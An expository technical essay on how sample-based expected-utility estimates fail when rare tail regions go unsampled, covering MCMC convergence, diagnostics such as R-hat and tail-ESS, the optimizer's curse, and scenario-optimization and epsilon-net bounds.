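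When a Metropolis chain is geometrically ergodic, the central limit theorem applies to every payoff with finite posterior variance. The error of a tail estimate then eventually shrinks as 1/√N, and a standard error is meaningful. But an agent can't learn from this result how many steps that takes. For a standard normal posterior and standard normal steps, Mengersen and Tweedie computed a bound that guarantees a total variation distance of 0.01 only after about 290 million steps. They think such bounds are probably too pessimistic by several orders of magnitude. Even a distance of 0.01 would do little to reassure the power plant operator, since the chain's distribution could still give zero probability to a meltdown region of probability 0.001.

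Without geometric ergodicity, the central limit theorem may fail, and the error can shrink more slowly than 1/√N. Suppose the posterior probability beyond x falls as x^(−r). Mengersen and Tweedie conjectured that the distance between the chain's distribution and the posterior shrinks as n^(−r), where n is the number of steps. *A note on diffusive/random-walk behaviour in Metropolis–Hastings algorithms* (2026) gives a slower rate, n^(−r/2), for normally distributed steps. For the Cauchy distribution r is 1, so at this slower rate, cutting the distance by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many steps.

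The paper proves that a variant called the guided walk, which keeps moving in one direction until a proposal is rejected, doubles the exponent to r. The Cauchy chain would then need 10 times as many steps instead of 100 times as many. For a finite set of states, this kind of modification can at most double the rate, so the guided walk reduces the heavy-tail problem but doesn't remove it.

A sampler can also have the correct tail in the long run and still estimate it badly. *Ergodic Central limit theorem for subgeometric Markov chains* (2025) studies the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which moves uphill on the log density, adds random noise and accepts every move. When the posterior has a power-law tail, the tail of the algorithm's long-run distribution falls at the same rate. But convergence is slow, and the central limit theorem fails for some payoffs.

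Large jumps are the natural remedy, but the same paper finds that the sampler it studies drifts away and never settles if the noise has a heavier tail than the posterior. *Lévy Langevin Monte Carlo for sampling from heavy-tailed target distributions* (Behme and Lütke Schwienhorst, 2025) uses a process that jumps at random times and proves that this process converges exponentially fast on heavy-tailed targets, which classical Langevin methods cannot in general guarantee.

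Automatic tuning is less promising. Many programs adjust a random walk's step sizes as it runs, but *Upper and lower bounds on the subgeometric convergence of adaptive Markov chain* (2024) points to cases where this improved local behaviour but failed to adapt to tail probabilities.

Random-walk Metropolis works much better on light tails than on heavy ones. *Robustness of random-walk Metropolis for steep potentials* (Power, 2026) shows that its acceptance rate stays stable on a wide range of light-tailed targets, where the acceptance rates of gradient-based methods can degrade badly. An agent with a heavy-tailed posterior can sometimes benefit from this by rewriting the model in terms of light-tailed variables.

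### Proposals that ignore the current value

The independence sampler is a Metropolis–Hastings chain that draws every candidate from one fixed proposal distribution. It accepts a move from θ to θ′ with probability min(1, w(θ′)/w(θ)), where w is the importance weight. The chain repeats a value many times if that value would have a large weight in importance sampling.

Mengersen and Tweedie prove that if no weight exceeds W, the chain's total variation distance from the target after n steps is at most (1 − 1/W)ⁿ, whatever the starting point. They also prove that the chain is not geometrically ergodic if the weights have no upper limit.

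Their proof also bounds the chance that the chain misses a region. If no weight exceeds W, the chain enters any region of posterior probability p with probability at least p/W at every step, so the chance of missing it in N steps is at most (1 − p/W)^N. This is the clustering formula with W in place of c. For a standard normal posterior and a normal proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, W is 2, so a region of probability 0.001 has at most a 0.7% chance of being missed in 10,000 steps.

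A proposal that looks just as sensible can fail. For the same posterior, Mengersen and Tweedie consider a normal proposal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, which has the right shape but is slightly misplaced. The weight is then exp(1/2 − θ), which grows without limit as θ falls.

The posterior probability below −3 is 0.00135, so 10,000 draws should include 13 or 14 from that region. But the proposal generates a candidate below −3 only about once in 32,000 steps, so a chain that starts above −3 has a 73% chance of never entering the region in 10,000 steps. If it enters, it stays for 43 steps on average, because it rejects nearly all candidates above −3. Importance sampling with 10,000 draws from this proposal would also miss the region 73% of the time.

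### A mean that does not exist

The examples so far had a correct answer that the draws failed to approach. *Bayesian Dragons* (Major, 2017) describes an insurance case in which the expected loss is infinite and no finite sample can show it.

Major, an actuary, tried to reproduce a published 29-parameter model of insurance losses that its author had fitted by MCMC. He used importance sampling instead, and the estimated mean loss did not stabilize even after tens of millions of draws. He eventually traced the instability to the number of dimensions, but it had already led him to ask whether the quantity he was estimating had a finite variance.

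He answered the question for a simpler model. The logarithm of a loss is normal with unknown mean μ and unknown variance v, and both have flat priors. Given the parameters, the expected loss is exp(μ + v/2). The derivation goes as follows:

1. With n observed losses, the posterior density of v falls only as a power of v when v is large.
2. The expected loss, averaged over μ, grows exponentially in v.
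3. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the integral of their product is infinite. The predictive mean, which is the expected size of the next loss, therefore does not exist.

Major's numerical example has 11 observations whose logarithms have a variance of 1. The contribution to the mean falls until v is about 8 and then rises forever, so any finite answer depends on where the integration stops, even though about 99.95% of the posterior probability lies below v = 15.

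Sampling also cuts off the calculation, at the largest v drawn. Suppose the observed logarithms average 0, so a typical loss is about 1. By direct calculation, the expected loss averaged over 1,000 independent draws of v is usually below 10, but over a million draws it usually exceeds a trillion. Every such average is finite because it is taken over finitely many finite numbers. A random-walk chain on v would take even longer to reach the large values, and the running average might look stable in the meantime.

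The model Major set out to reproduce has a finite mean because its author capped the variances at 1. Without the cap, the mean would be infinite, but only because of variances above 500, and more than 99.99% of the posterior probability lies below 0.00004. Major thought it unlikely that any MCMC run would ever reach variances that large. The choice between caps of 0.01, 1 and 500 made no material difference for this data set, though he warned that it might for others.

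Whether a decision should depend on such improbable variances is debatable. They come from a convenient prior, and few actuaries would defend the infinite mean as a forecast. Even so, the agent should decide deliberately whether to cap the variances, and the sampler hides that choice because the length of the run acts as a cap. Major notes that quantiles, such as the loss exceeded 5% of the time, should remain well behaved in these models, but an agent that maximizes expected utility with unbounded losses needs the mean.

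### What R-hat and tail-ESS measure

Users of MCMC normally check their output with two statistics. The first, R-hat (R̂), compares several chains that started from different places. If W is the average variance within a chain and B is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains

R̂ ≈ √(1 + B/W)

R̂ is close to 1 when the chains agree. If four chains each have a variance of 1 and their means are 0, 0, 0 and 1, the variance of the means, B, is 0.25 and R̂ is about 1.12. The usual version also cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which exposes a chain that is still drifting.

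Vehtari and colleagues showed that the usual R̂ can miss problems in the tails. They simulated four chains of 1,000 draws and gave one of them a third of the others' variance, as if it had failed to explore the tails. The means agreed, so R̂ did not detect the problem. They proposed two changes. Rank normalization replaces each value with a score based on its rank among all the draws, so that R̂ still works when the variance is infinite. Folding replaces each value with its distance from the median, so that a difference in spread becomes a difference in location. The new R̂ is the larger of the values with and without folding, and it detected the faulty chain. They recommend running at least four chains and using the draws only if the new R̂ is below 1.01.

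The other statistic is the effective sample size (ESS), which they calculate separately for the tails. They convert each draw to 1 if it lies below the 5% quantile and to 0 otherwise, then compute the ESS of that sequence from its autocorrelations. They do the same at the 95% quantile and call the smaller result the tail-ESS. They recommend an ESS of at least 400.

These checks do catch some serious failures. Vehtari and colleagues ran a standard gradient-based sampler on 50 independent Cauchy variables, with four chains of 1,000 draws each. The lowest tail-ESS was 34, a clear warning. They then rewrote each variable as a ratio of light-tailed ones, and every R̂ and ESS passed. The estimated means still varied widely, because a Cauchy distribution has no mean. A sampler can therefore pass these checks and still have the kind of problem that Major found.

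Tail-ESS is a poor guide to regions much rarer than 5%. A value of 400 corresponds to roughly 400 independent draws, for which the resolution limit is 0.0025. The limit is higher for a heavy-tailed posterior, because clusters get longer further out. Four thousand independent draws would miss a region of probability 0.0001 in 67% of runs, and the same number of draws with a mean cluster size of 20 would miss it in 98%. When all four chains miss the region, they agree with one another, so R̂ does not reveal the miss. Computing R̂ and the ESS for the region itself does not help either, because the sequence of zeros and ones is then all zeros and both statistics are undefined.

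Separated modes (peaks of the posterior) are a different problem. A chain may fail to cross the low-probability gap between two modes even when each holds half of the probability. The time it takes to cross depends on the gap, whereas the time to reach a thin tail depends on how little probability the tail has. R̂ is much better at detecting separated modes, because chains that start near different modes will disagree, while chains that miss a thin tail may show no sign of a problem. When chains disagree in this way, the ESS of Vehtari and colleagues drops to about the number of modes found.

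One suggestion for extreme quantiles, where there are few draws, is to fit an extreme-value model to the tail. This can put probability beyond the largest draw, but it assumes that the unseen part of the tail continues the shape of the seen part, so it would not reveal a separate failure region with no draws in it. Error estimates for tail quantities are also incomplete for some methods. *MCMC Importance Sampling via Moreau-Yosida Envelopes* (2025) estimates posterior quantiles by running a chain on an approximation to the posterior and reweighting its draws. It is not yet known whether the errors of these estimates become normally distributed as the run gets longer, which would justify the usual confidence intervals.

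## What happens when the action is chosen on the same samples

Suppose the sampler has none of these faults and returns N independent draws from the exact posterior. The sampled expected utility is then an unbiased estimate for any action fixed in advance, but the highest estimate among many actions is still biased upward.

### Why the highest score is too high

Let a* be the action with the highest true expected utility, and let â be the action with the highest score on the draws. The proof has three steps:

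1. On every set of draws, â scores at least as high as a*, so ÊU(â) ≥ ÊU(a*).
2. Average both sides over all the sets of draws that the sampler might have returned. Since a* does not depend on the draws, its score is unbiased and averages out to EU(a*). The average of ÊU(â) is therefore at least EU(a*).
3. No action has a higher true expected utility than a*, so EU(a*) ≥ EU(â) whichever action the agent picks.

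Together these give

E[ÊU(â)] ≥ EU(a*) ≥ E[EU(â)]

where E is the average over sets of draws. The first inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The maximum of several numbers is a convex function of them. The proof does not require the errors of different actions to be independent, which is just as well, because the agent scores every action on the same draws.

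*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives nearly the same proof and adds that the agent is disappointed on average if there is any chance of picking a worse action. The disappointment has two parts, one for each inequality. The agent overestimates what the best action can achieve, and it may also pick a worse action, which is regret. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, emphasizes that the curse is the over-optimistic estimate and that the decision need not be bad.

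### How large the overestimate is

Smith and Winkler studied this selection effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse* (2006), in the context of decision analysis, where analysts rank projects by uncertain estimates of their value. One of their examples has three options with evenly spaced true values. Each option's estimate is unbiased, and its error has a standard deviation of 1. The figures here come from their *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (2007).

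| Spacing between true values | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error. The effect therefore fades more slowly than it first appeared, and it is still noticeable when the agent nearly always chooses correctly. When the options are equally good, the disappointment is entirely overestimation, with no regret. The disappointment also grows with the number of options. For independent normal errors, it averages 0.85 standard deviations with three equal options, 2.04 with 30 and 3.24 with 1,000.

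Errors from rare losses have a different shape. If an action costs an extra L in a region of probability p, and k of the N draws fall there, its score exceeds its true expected utility by

L × (p − k/N)

The overestimate of an action's value can't be more than Lp, the whole expected loss, and it equals Lp when no samples fall in the region. An underestimate can be much larger. For a single action, the many small overestimates and the few large underestimates cancel on average. But an agent choosing among many actions passes over the underestimated ones.

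This can happen even when each action is easy to assess on its own. A region expected to contain five draws is empty in only 0.7% of samples. But if 1,000 actions each have their losses in a different such region, about seven will look free of risk, and the agent will probably choose one of them.

### What exact Bayes guarantees

An agent that could calculate its posterior expectations exactly would not need to correct for any of this. For such an agent, EU(a) is the average payoff of a over the posterior, and this is true of every action, including the one it ends up choosing. The choice depends only on the data D, which the posterior already takes into account. So

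E[U(θ, a*) | D] = EU(a*)

According to its own beliefs, the agent will on average get exactly the value it calculated, whether it searches through three actions or a million.

Smith and Winkler's remedy for noisy estimates relies on the same fact. They propose combining each estimate with a prior over the true values, which pulls extreme estimates towards the prior, and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that this also leads to better choices. Let k be the option with the highest posterior mean, and j the option with the highest raw estimate. The average true value of k minus that of j equals the average difference between their posterior means, which cannot be negative because k's is the highest. The two methods can disagree when some estimates are noisier than others, because a lower but more precise estimate may then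 have the higher posterior mean.

An agent that works from draws loses the guarantee because its choice depends on the draws as well as the data, and ÊU(â) is not its posterior expectation of the payoff. One commenter on the blog post was puzzled because the curse seemed to violate the tower property, the rule that averaging conditional expectations gives the overall expectation. The commenter resolved this by noting that sampling only estimates the payoffs, so the choice is itself random. Both agents have the same prior, model and data, so the disappointment considered here comes entirely from computation.

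### Whether the prior is right

The guarantee holds relative to the agent's own prior. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that this makes it weaker than it looks. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide to a goal once someone optimizes for it. Demski disputes the claim, which he also finds in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, that an agent can avoid this problem by spreading its uncertainty over many hypotheses and maximizing expected value.

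His main point is that the no-disappointment argument assumes the prior is objectively correct. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* makes the same point with a flat prior, under which the posterior means are the raw estimates. If the three equally good options from the table each have a true value of 0, an agent with a flat prior expects 0.85 and gets 0, although it has calculated everything correctly.

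Realizability is a weaker assumption, requiring only that one of the agent's hypotheses be exactly true. Demski considers this unrealistic too, because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to model. Without realizability, an agent can observe that its estimates keep coming out too high, update on this and still overestimate. He thinks calibrated learning, which corrects estimates according to their track record, handles this problem better. But it offers little protection against errors at extreme values the agent has rarely encountered.

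Demski also asks why averaging many imperfect utility functions should give one that is safe to optimize. If the correct function has a weight of less than one half, the best action for the mixture may sacrifice it completely to satisfy the others. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal prompted the essay, agreed in the comments that realizability is necessary, but replied that a complete sacrifice is likely only if the correct utility is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply once some key variable is lost, maximizing expected value will tend to preserve that variable. Both accepted that the outcome depends on such assumptions.

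Demski's objection concerns a wrong prior, and the sampling problem concerns an agent that can't compute its posterior, so solving one doesn't solve the other. The two also differ in how much weight unlikely hypotheses get. In an exact calculation, a loss of 1,000 under a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 outweighs a gain of 0.9 under all the others. If the hypothesis falls in a region with no samples, the estimate leaves it out, so no loss under it can outweigh even the smallest gain elsewhere.

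### A thousand cells

Divide a posterior into 1,000 cells of equal probability, and let the agent insure as many of them as it likes. Insuring a cell earns 0.5 and costs 1,000 if the truth lies there. The true expected utility of insuring one cell is

0.5 − 1,000 × 0.001 = −0.5

so the best action is to insure none, which has an expected utility of 0.

Suppose the agent now scores each cell on 1,000 independent posterior draws. If a cell contains k draws, insuring it scores 0.5 − 1,000 × k/1,000, or 0.5 − k. An empty cell scores 0.5, and any other cell scores −0.5 or lower. The agent therefore insures exactly the empty cells, of which there are about 368, give or take 10.

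Every draw lies outside the insured cells, so this action pays 368 × 0.5, or 184, at all 1,000 draws. Its sampled expected utility is therefore 184, and it looks riskless because the estimated standard error is zero.

The insured cells actually hold 36.8% of the posterior probability. The agent has a 63% chance of keeping its 184 and a 37% chance of paying out 1,000, for a net loss of 816. Its true expected utility is 184 − 0.368 × 1,000, or −184, so the estimate of 184 is too high by 368. Half of this error is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the value of the best available action, which is 0. The other half is regret, the expected utility the agent loses by not choosing that action.

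The individual cells' scores are unbiased and average −0.5 over repeated sampling. The bias comes from choosing the higher-scoring option, insuring or not insuring, in each cell. A cell adds 0.5 to the total when it is empty and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.184, whereas the true value of the better option is 0. Over 1,000 cells, the total averages 184.

If the agent had picked 368 cells before sampling, about 368 of the 1,000 draws would have landed in them, give or take 15, and the score would have been close to −184. The chance of every draw missing those cells would have been about 10^−199, but it is a certainty when the agent picks the cells after seeing the draws. A second set of 1,000 draws would reveal the mistake, because about 368 of them would fall in the insured cells.

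### Two separate errors

The resolution limit and the selection effect both contribute to this result, and we can separate them by changing the number of draws. With N draws, the agent insures a cell if fewer than N/2,000 draws fall in it. The table gives averages over repeated sampling.

| Draws | Empty cells | Cells insured | Sampled expected utility | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
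| 1,000 | 368 | 368 | 184 | −184 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 199 | 50 | −100 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 29 | 4 | −15 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 draws, the resolution limit is a tenth of a cell's probability, and there is hardly ever an empty cell. The agent still insures 29 cells because, by chance, they contain four draws or fewer instead of about ten. The selection effect therefore occurs even without an empty region, and it goes away only when the counts are precise enough that none of the 1,000 cells looks twice as safe as it is.

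The resolution limit can also make estimates inaccurate without any selection effect. Suppose an inspector only has to estimate the expected utility of running the earlier power plant, which has a meltdown probability of 0.0001 and a payoff of −20,000 in a meltdown. The inspector isn't choosing an action, so there is no selection effect and the estimate is right on average. But no sample of 1,000 draws gives an estimate near the true value of −1. The estimate is 1 in 90% of samples and −19 or lower in nearly all the rest.

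Scoring the chosen action again on fresh draws removes the selection effect from its estimate, but it doesn't fix the resolution limit, because another 1,000 draws have the same 90% chance of missing the meltdown region.

### How the empty region grows with freedom of choice

How much probability a region of hidden losses can contain depends on how freely the agent can shape that region. If an action is harmful only above a cutoff that the agent can choose, the agent will place the cutoff just above the largest draw. The average probability beyond that point equals the chance that one more draw would exceed all N existing draws. Each of the N + 1 draws is equally likely to be the largest, so this chance is 1/(N + 1). For 1,000 draws it is 0.1%, about the same as the resolution limit.

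Next, suppose that the agent can place its losses in any one interval. It will choose the widest gap between neighbouring draws, measured by posterior probability. For a continuous posterior, the calculation is as follows:

1. N draws divide the posterior into n = N + 1 gaps, including the two tails. The average probability of a gap is 1/n.
2. The gaps behave like n independent exponential waiting times, each divided by their total.
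3. With n waiting times of mean 1 running, the first to end takes 1/n on average. The next takes a further 1/(n − 1), and so on down to 1 for the last. The longest therefore averages Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.
4. Dividing by the total, which averages n, gives an average largest gap of Hₙ/n. (For exponential waiting times, this division is exact.)

With 1,000 draws this is 7.49/1,001, or about 0.75%. An agent that can choose any gap therefore has about 7.5 times as much unsampled probability to exploit as one confined to a single tail.

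The same reasoning applies to an agent that can spread its losses over several gaps. On average, the k largest gaps have a combined probability of (k/n)(1 + Hₙ − Hₖ).

| Where the agent can place its losses | Average probability of the largest empty region, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|
| One fixed tail | 0.1% |
| Any one gap | 0.75% |
| Any 10 gaps | 5.6% |
| Any 100 gaps | 33% |
| Anywhere | 100% |

In the last row, the agent uses every gap by betting that the truth exactly equals one of the 1,000 draws. This bet wins at every draw but loses with probability 1 if the posterior is continuous.

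### Decisions with a fixed number of variables

Many practical decisions fall between these extremes. An engineer might set ten dimensions of a bridge to minimize its cost while keeping it safe in every sampled state of the world. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, study decisions of this kind. The agent sets d numbers, written together as x. For each state, the acceptable values of x form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The agent draws N states and finds the cheapest x that is acceptable in all of them. Let V be the probability of the states in which that x is not acceptable. Their Theorem 1 states that the average of V is at most

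d/(N + 1)

when the problem has a unique solution. The reason is much the same as for the tail beyond the largest draw:

1. Call a sampled state a support constraint if removing it would change the solution. In a convex problem with d variables there are at most d of these, just as two lines are enough to pin down a corner in the plane.
2. Draw N + 1 states, set one aside and solve the problem with the rest. The solution fails in the state set aside only if putting that state back would change the solution, which makes it a support constraint of the full problem.
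3. Each of the N + 1 states is equally likely to be the one set aside, and at most d of them are support constraints. So the chance of failure is at most d/(N + 1).

With 1,000 draws, the average is at most 1% for ten variables and 10% for a hundred. The bound holds for any posterior, so the agent does not need to know its shape.

The insurance example is a problem of this type with 1,000 variables, one for the amount of cover on each cell, so the bound is 1,000/1,001, which is too close to 1 to be useful. But the argument behind the bound gives the correct figure. A draw is a support constraint only if it is alone in its cell, because removing one of two draws from a cell changes nothing. On average, 36.8% of 1,001 draws are alone in their cells, which matches the probability that the agent insures.

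Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, derive a bound on the whole distribution of V:

P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N − i), summed over i = 0, 1, …, d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i draws out of N. The right-hand side is the probability that fewer than d of the N draws land in a fixed region of probability ε. With one variable, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, the probability that no draw lands in the region. Each of the d terms integrates to 1/(N + 1) over ε from 0 to 1, so their sum integrates to the average of d/(N + 1). The bound is exact for problems that always have d support constraints, so improving it requires further assumptions.

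One example is the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 random points in the plane. Its three variables are slope, height and width. The formula gives a probability of at least 1 − 10^−5 that the strip covers at least 99% of the underlying distribution. With ten variables, getting V below 0.1% with the same confidence takes 29,513 draws.

These results limit how often a solution fails, but not how badly. Calafiore and Campi give an extreme example in which the agent wants x to be as small as possible. Any x of 0 or more is acceptable, except in a region of probability one in a million, where x must be at least a million. An agent with 1,000 draws will almost certainly choose 0. Calafiore and Campi present this partly as an advantage, since ignoring a tiny set of bad cases can greatly improve performance in all the others. For an agent that maximizes expected utility, it is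 an advantage only if the loss in the ignored region is small enough, and the agent can't tell that from its draws.

### A bound for any family of regions

The count of support constraints depends on convexity. Suppose that an action has a single adjustable number x and causes a loss whenever sin(xθ) is positive. For a large x, this happens in nearly half of a continuous posterior. Yet for almost any set of N draws, some large x makes the sine negative at all of them, so adjusting one variable is enough to make the draws show no loss. Finding that x would take a search over about 2^N values, which a real agent could do with 20 draws but not with 1,000.

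A general bound has to hold for every action at once. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, distinguish this from a guarantee that holds for each decision separately, and point out that the separate guarantee does not limit the optimizer's curse. When there are M possible actions, each with its own loss region fixed before sampling, a simple way to get a joint guarantee is to add up the chances of failure. The chance that any loss region with a probability of p or more is empty is at most

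M × (1 − p)^N

For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence, this rules out empty loss regions above 0.3% for one action, 1.0% for a thousand actions and 1.7% for a million. The limit rises only with the logarithm of M, so adding a few more actions makes little difference. But M can be enormous when an action combines many separate choices. In the insurance example, the agent has 2^1,000 possible actions and the limit is about 50%, not far above the 37% it actually insures.

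If the number of possible regions is infinite, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension takes the place of M. It is the size v of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset. For intervals on a line, v is 2, because an interval can contain both of two points, either one alone, or neither, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. For regions made of up to k separate intervals, v is 2k, and for the sine regions it is infinite.

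Mathematicians call a set of draws an ε-net if it has at least one draw in every region of the family with a probability of ε or more. The ε-net theorem gives a limit on how often independent draws fail to be one. In one standard form, for N at least 8/ε and at least v, the chance that some region of probability ε or more is empty is at most

2 × (2eN/v)^v × 2^(−εN/2)

where e is 2.718…. The proof compares the draws with an imaginary second set:

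1. Suppose that some region with a probability of at least ε contains none of the N draws. Take N more draws. With probability at least one half, at least εN/2 of these land in the region.
2. Pool the 2N draws. The region contains at least εN/2 of the pool, and all of them belong to the second set. If the pool is divided at random into two halves, the chance of this for a given group of draws is at most 2^(−εN/2).
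3. A family of VC dimension v can pick out at most (2eN/v)^v different groups from a pool of 2N. Multiplying the chance by this number covers every region in the family, and the factor of 2 comes from step 1.

So the number of draws the agent needs grows roughly as (v/ε) × log(1/ε). Equivalently, with N draws, the largest empty region has probability at most about (v/N) × log(N/v), up to a constant. The same logarithm appears in the calculation for gaps on a line.

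The theorem's constants are loose. For intervals and 1,000 draws, it guarantees with 95% confidence that no empty interval has a probability above about 6%, while direct calculation gives a limit of 1.0%. But the guarantee covers every region in the family, so it holds however the agent searches and whether or not it finds the optimum. Calafiore and Campi's bound applies only to the optimal solution, so it can hold even when the VC dimension is infinite.

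### Errors that a second sample repeats

These bounds, and the proof that the disappointment comes from selection, assume that each fixed action's score is unbiased. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines biased scores for policies learned from historical data, such as rules for assigning treatments to patients. Analysts fit a model to the data, use it to find the best policy, and often use a model again to estimate how well that policy will do. The errors come from the fitted model, not from posterior draws, but an optimizer exploits them in the same way.

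A common safeguard is to split the data, choosing the policy with one model and evaluating it with another. This works if the predictions are unbiased. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which it fails. The outcome of a treatment rises linearly from 0 at a dose of 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly chosen doses fits a straight line through the origin, with a typical error of only about 0.06. The optimizer picks a dose of 1, for which the line predicts 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Fitting a second dataset would give the same line, so the evaluation would repeat the error.

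A model of the right form can fail too. In their other constructed example, nearly all refugees in the historical data went to city B, and employment depends on a personal characteristic but not on the city. The data contain too few people in city A to separate the effect of the characteristic from its interaction with the city. Ridge regression, a method that shrinks coefficients to keep them stable, splits the effect evenly between the two. The model then predicts that sending some people to A will help them, although the city makes no difference. This mistake barely affects the model's accuracy because hardly anyone in the data went to A. The same mistake recurs in every new sample of that size.

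To test this on a realistic problem, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 locations in the United States, designing the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. Model-based evaluation still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%, which is within the range of 22% to 75% in published work on refugee matching. This shows that the original method would have produced large estimates whether or not the gains were real, though it does not show that the published gains are false. One of the teams whose work they criticized has since developed estimates that do not depend on a model of the outcomes. In a survey of *Management Science* articles, 53 of the 55 that met their criteria used model-based evaluation, and 35 of those evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it.

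A sampler can have the same kind of repeatable error. Suppose an agent chooses an action using samples from one run of a Metropolis chain, then checks it on a second run of the same length. If the runs are too short to reach the far tails of a Cauchy posterior, both will almost certainly miss them, and the two scores will agree despite the error.

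## When a missing tail changes the decision

Many empty regions are harmless, because an empty region can change a decision only if the actions have different payoffs there. For example, an earthquake strong enough to destroy the power plant whether or not the plant is running lowers the expected utility of both actions equally. An operator whose draws include no such earthquake still ranks the two correctly.

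To find out how different they must be, compare the action that looks best on the draws with a rival. Let p be the posterior probability of the empty region, g the chosen action's average advantage outside it, and h its average disadvantage inside. If the draws represent the rest of the posterior accurately, the agent has chosen wrongly when

p × h > (1 − p) × g

A region of probability 0.001 therefore matters if the disadvantage there is more than 999 times the advantage elsewhere.

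### The break-even probability

In the power-plant example, let c be the cost of shutting down and L the loss in a meltdown, and let safe running cost nothing. Shutting down always costs c, while running costs pL on average, so the decision turns at

p = c/L

The earlier figures correspond to c = 1 and L = 2,001. When p is at the break-even point, the operator needs about 3L/c independent draws to have a 95% chance of at least one above the critical temperature. With c = 10 and L = 1,000,000, the break-even probability is 0.00001, so the operator needs about 300,000 draws. A Markov chain whose visits to the region last 20 draws on average would need about six million.

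The requirement is stricter than it may look, because at exactly the break-even point both actions are equally good and a wrong choice costs nothing. A better measure is the average regret from running when the plant should be shut down:

1. With fewer than L/c draws, a single draw above the critical temperature gives running an average loss of L/N or more, which exceeds c. The operator therefore runs the plant only if the region is empty, which has a probability of about e^(−Np).
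2. Running then has a regret of pL − c, so the average regret is (pL − c) × e^(−Np).
3. This is largest when p = c/L + 1/N, where it equals (L/N) × e^(−1 − Nc/L).

| Draws | Chance of a hit at the break-even point | Worst meltdown probability | Average regret there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.00101 | 364 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.00011 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.00002 | 1.4 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.000015 | 0.9 |

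(The last row uses the same calculation, except that the operator runs if at most two draws are above the critical temperature.) About 28,000 draws are enough to keep this regret below 10, the cost of one shutdown, whatever the meltdown probability. An operator who can tolerate that much regret needs only about a tenth of the 300,000 draws. But both numbers grow in proportion to L/c, so a loss ten times as large requires ten times as many draws.

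### Close fits and wrong decisions

Since only the probability above the critical temperature matters here, an approximation can be accurate nearly everywhere and still lead to the wrong action. In Lacoste-Julien and colleagues' power plant figure, the two standard fits described earlier keep the plant running. A third normal curve, chosen to minimize regret, leads to a shutdown, although it does not capture all aspects of the posterior. Infinitely many curves would do equally well, because there are only two possible actions and any curve that leads to a shutdown has zero regret.

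A numerical version shows that a close fit can still lead to the wrong decision. Temperature is scaled so that the main peak is a standard normal distribution, with 99.9% of the probability. The other 0.1% is in a small normal peak centred on 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the critical temperature is 5. The true probability of exceeding it is then 0.00098, about 98 times the break-even value of 0.00001. A single normal curve with the same mean and variance as the posterior gives every event a probability within one percentage point of the true one. But its probability of exceeding the critical temperature is 0.00000046, about 2,000 times too low. Because this is below the break-even value, the operator runs the plant.

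The operator could instead use a normal curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. This curve describes the posterior poorly. It gives a 38% chance that the temperature is within one unit of 0, when the true figure is 68%, and a 0.6% chance that it exceeds the critical temperature, which is about six times too high. The operator still correctly shuts down, but only because the error happens to be harmless at these stakes. If a meltdown cost 5,000, the break-even probability would be 0.002, and the same curve would cause an unnecessary shutdown.

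Designing an approximation around the loss does not guarantee the right action either. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) reworks the reactor example, and one of two methods designed this way still leaves the reactor on.

A set of draws can mislead in the same way. In 38% of samples of 1,000 independent draws from this posterior, no draw is above 5. A plot of such a sample would seem to fit a posterior with one peak well.

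### The case for very few draws

These numbers seem to conflict with a well-known argument that a few draws are often enough. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) starts from experiments in which the frequency of each answer people give roughly matches its posterior probability, as if each person had taken only one or a few draws. It concludes that an agent that takes so few draws may be making the best use of its time.

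Their basic model has two actions, one of which is correct in each possible state of the world. Let p, between 0.5 and 1, be the posterior probability that the better action is correct. The agent takes k draws and picks the action that is correct in most of them. If q is the chance that the majority favours the better action, the agent is right with probability

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

The agent does not know p, so they average over a uniform distribution for it. For odd k, this average works out to

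3/4 − 1/(4(k + 2))

The agent is therefore right 50% of the time if it guesses, 67% with one draw, 70% with three and 71% with five. Unlimited draws would bring it only to 75%, so the first draw provides two thirds of the possible improvement. Choosing between two actions takes much less precision than measuring a probability. For contrast, Vul and colleagues cite Bernoulli's estimate that "moral certainty" about the probability itself would take more than 25,000 samples.

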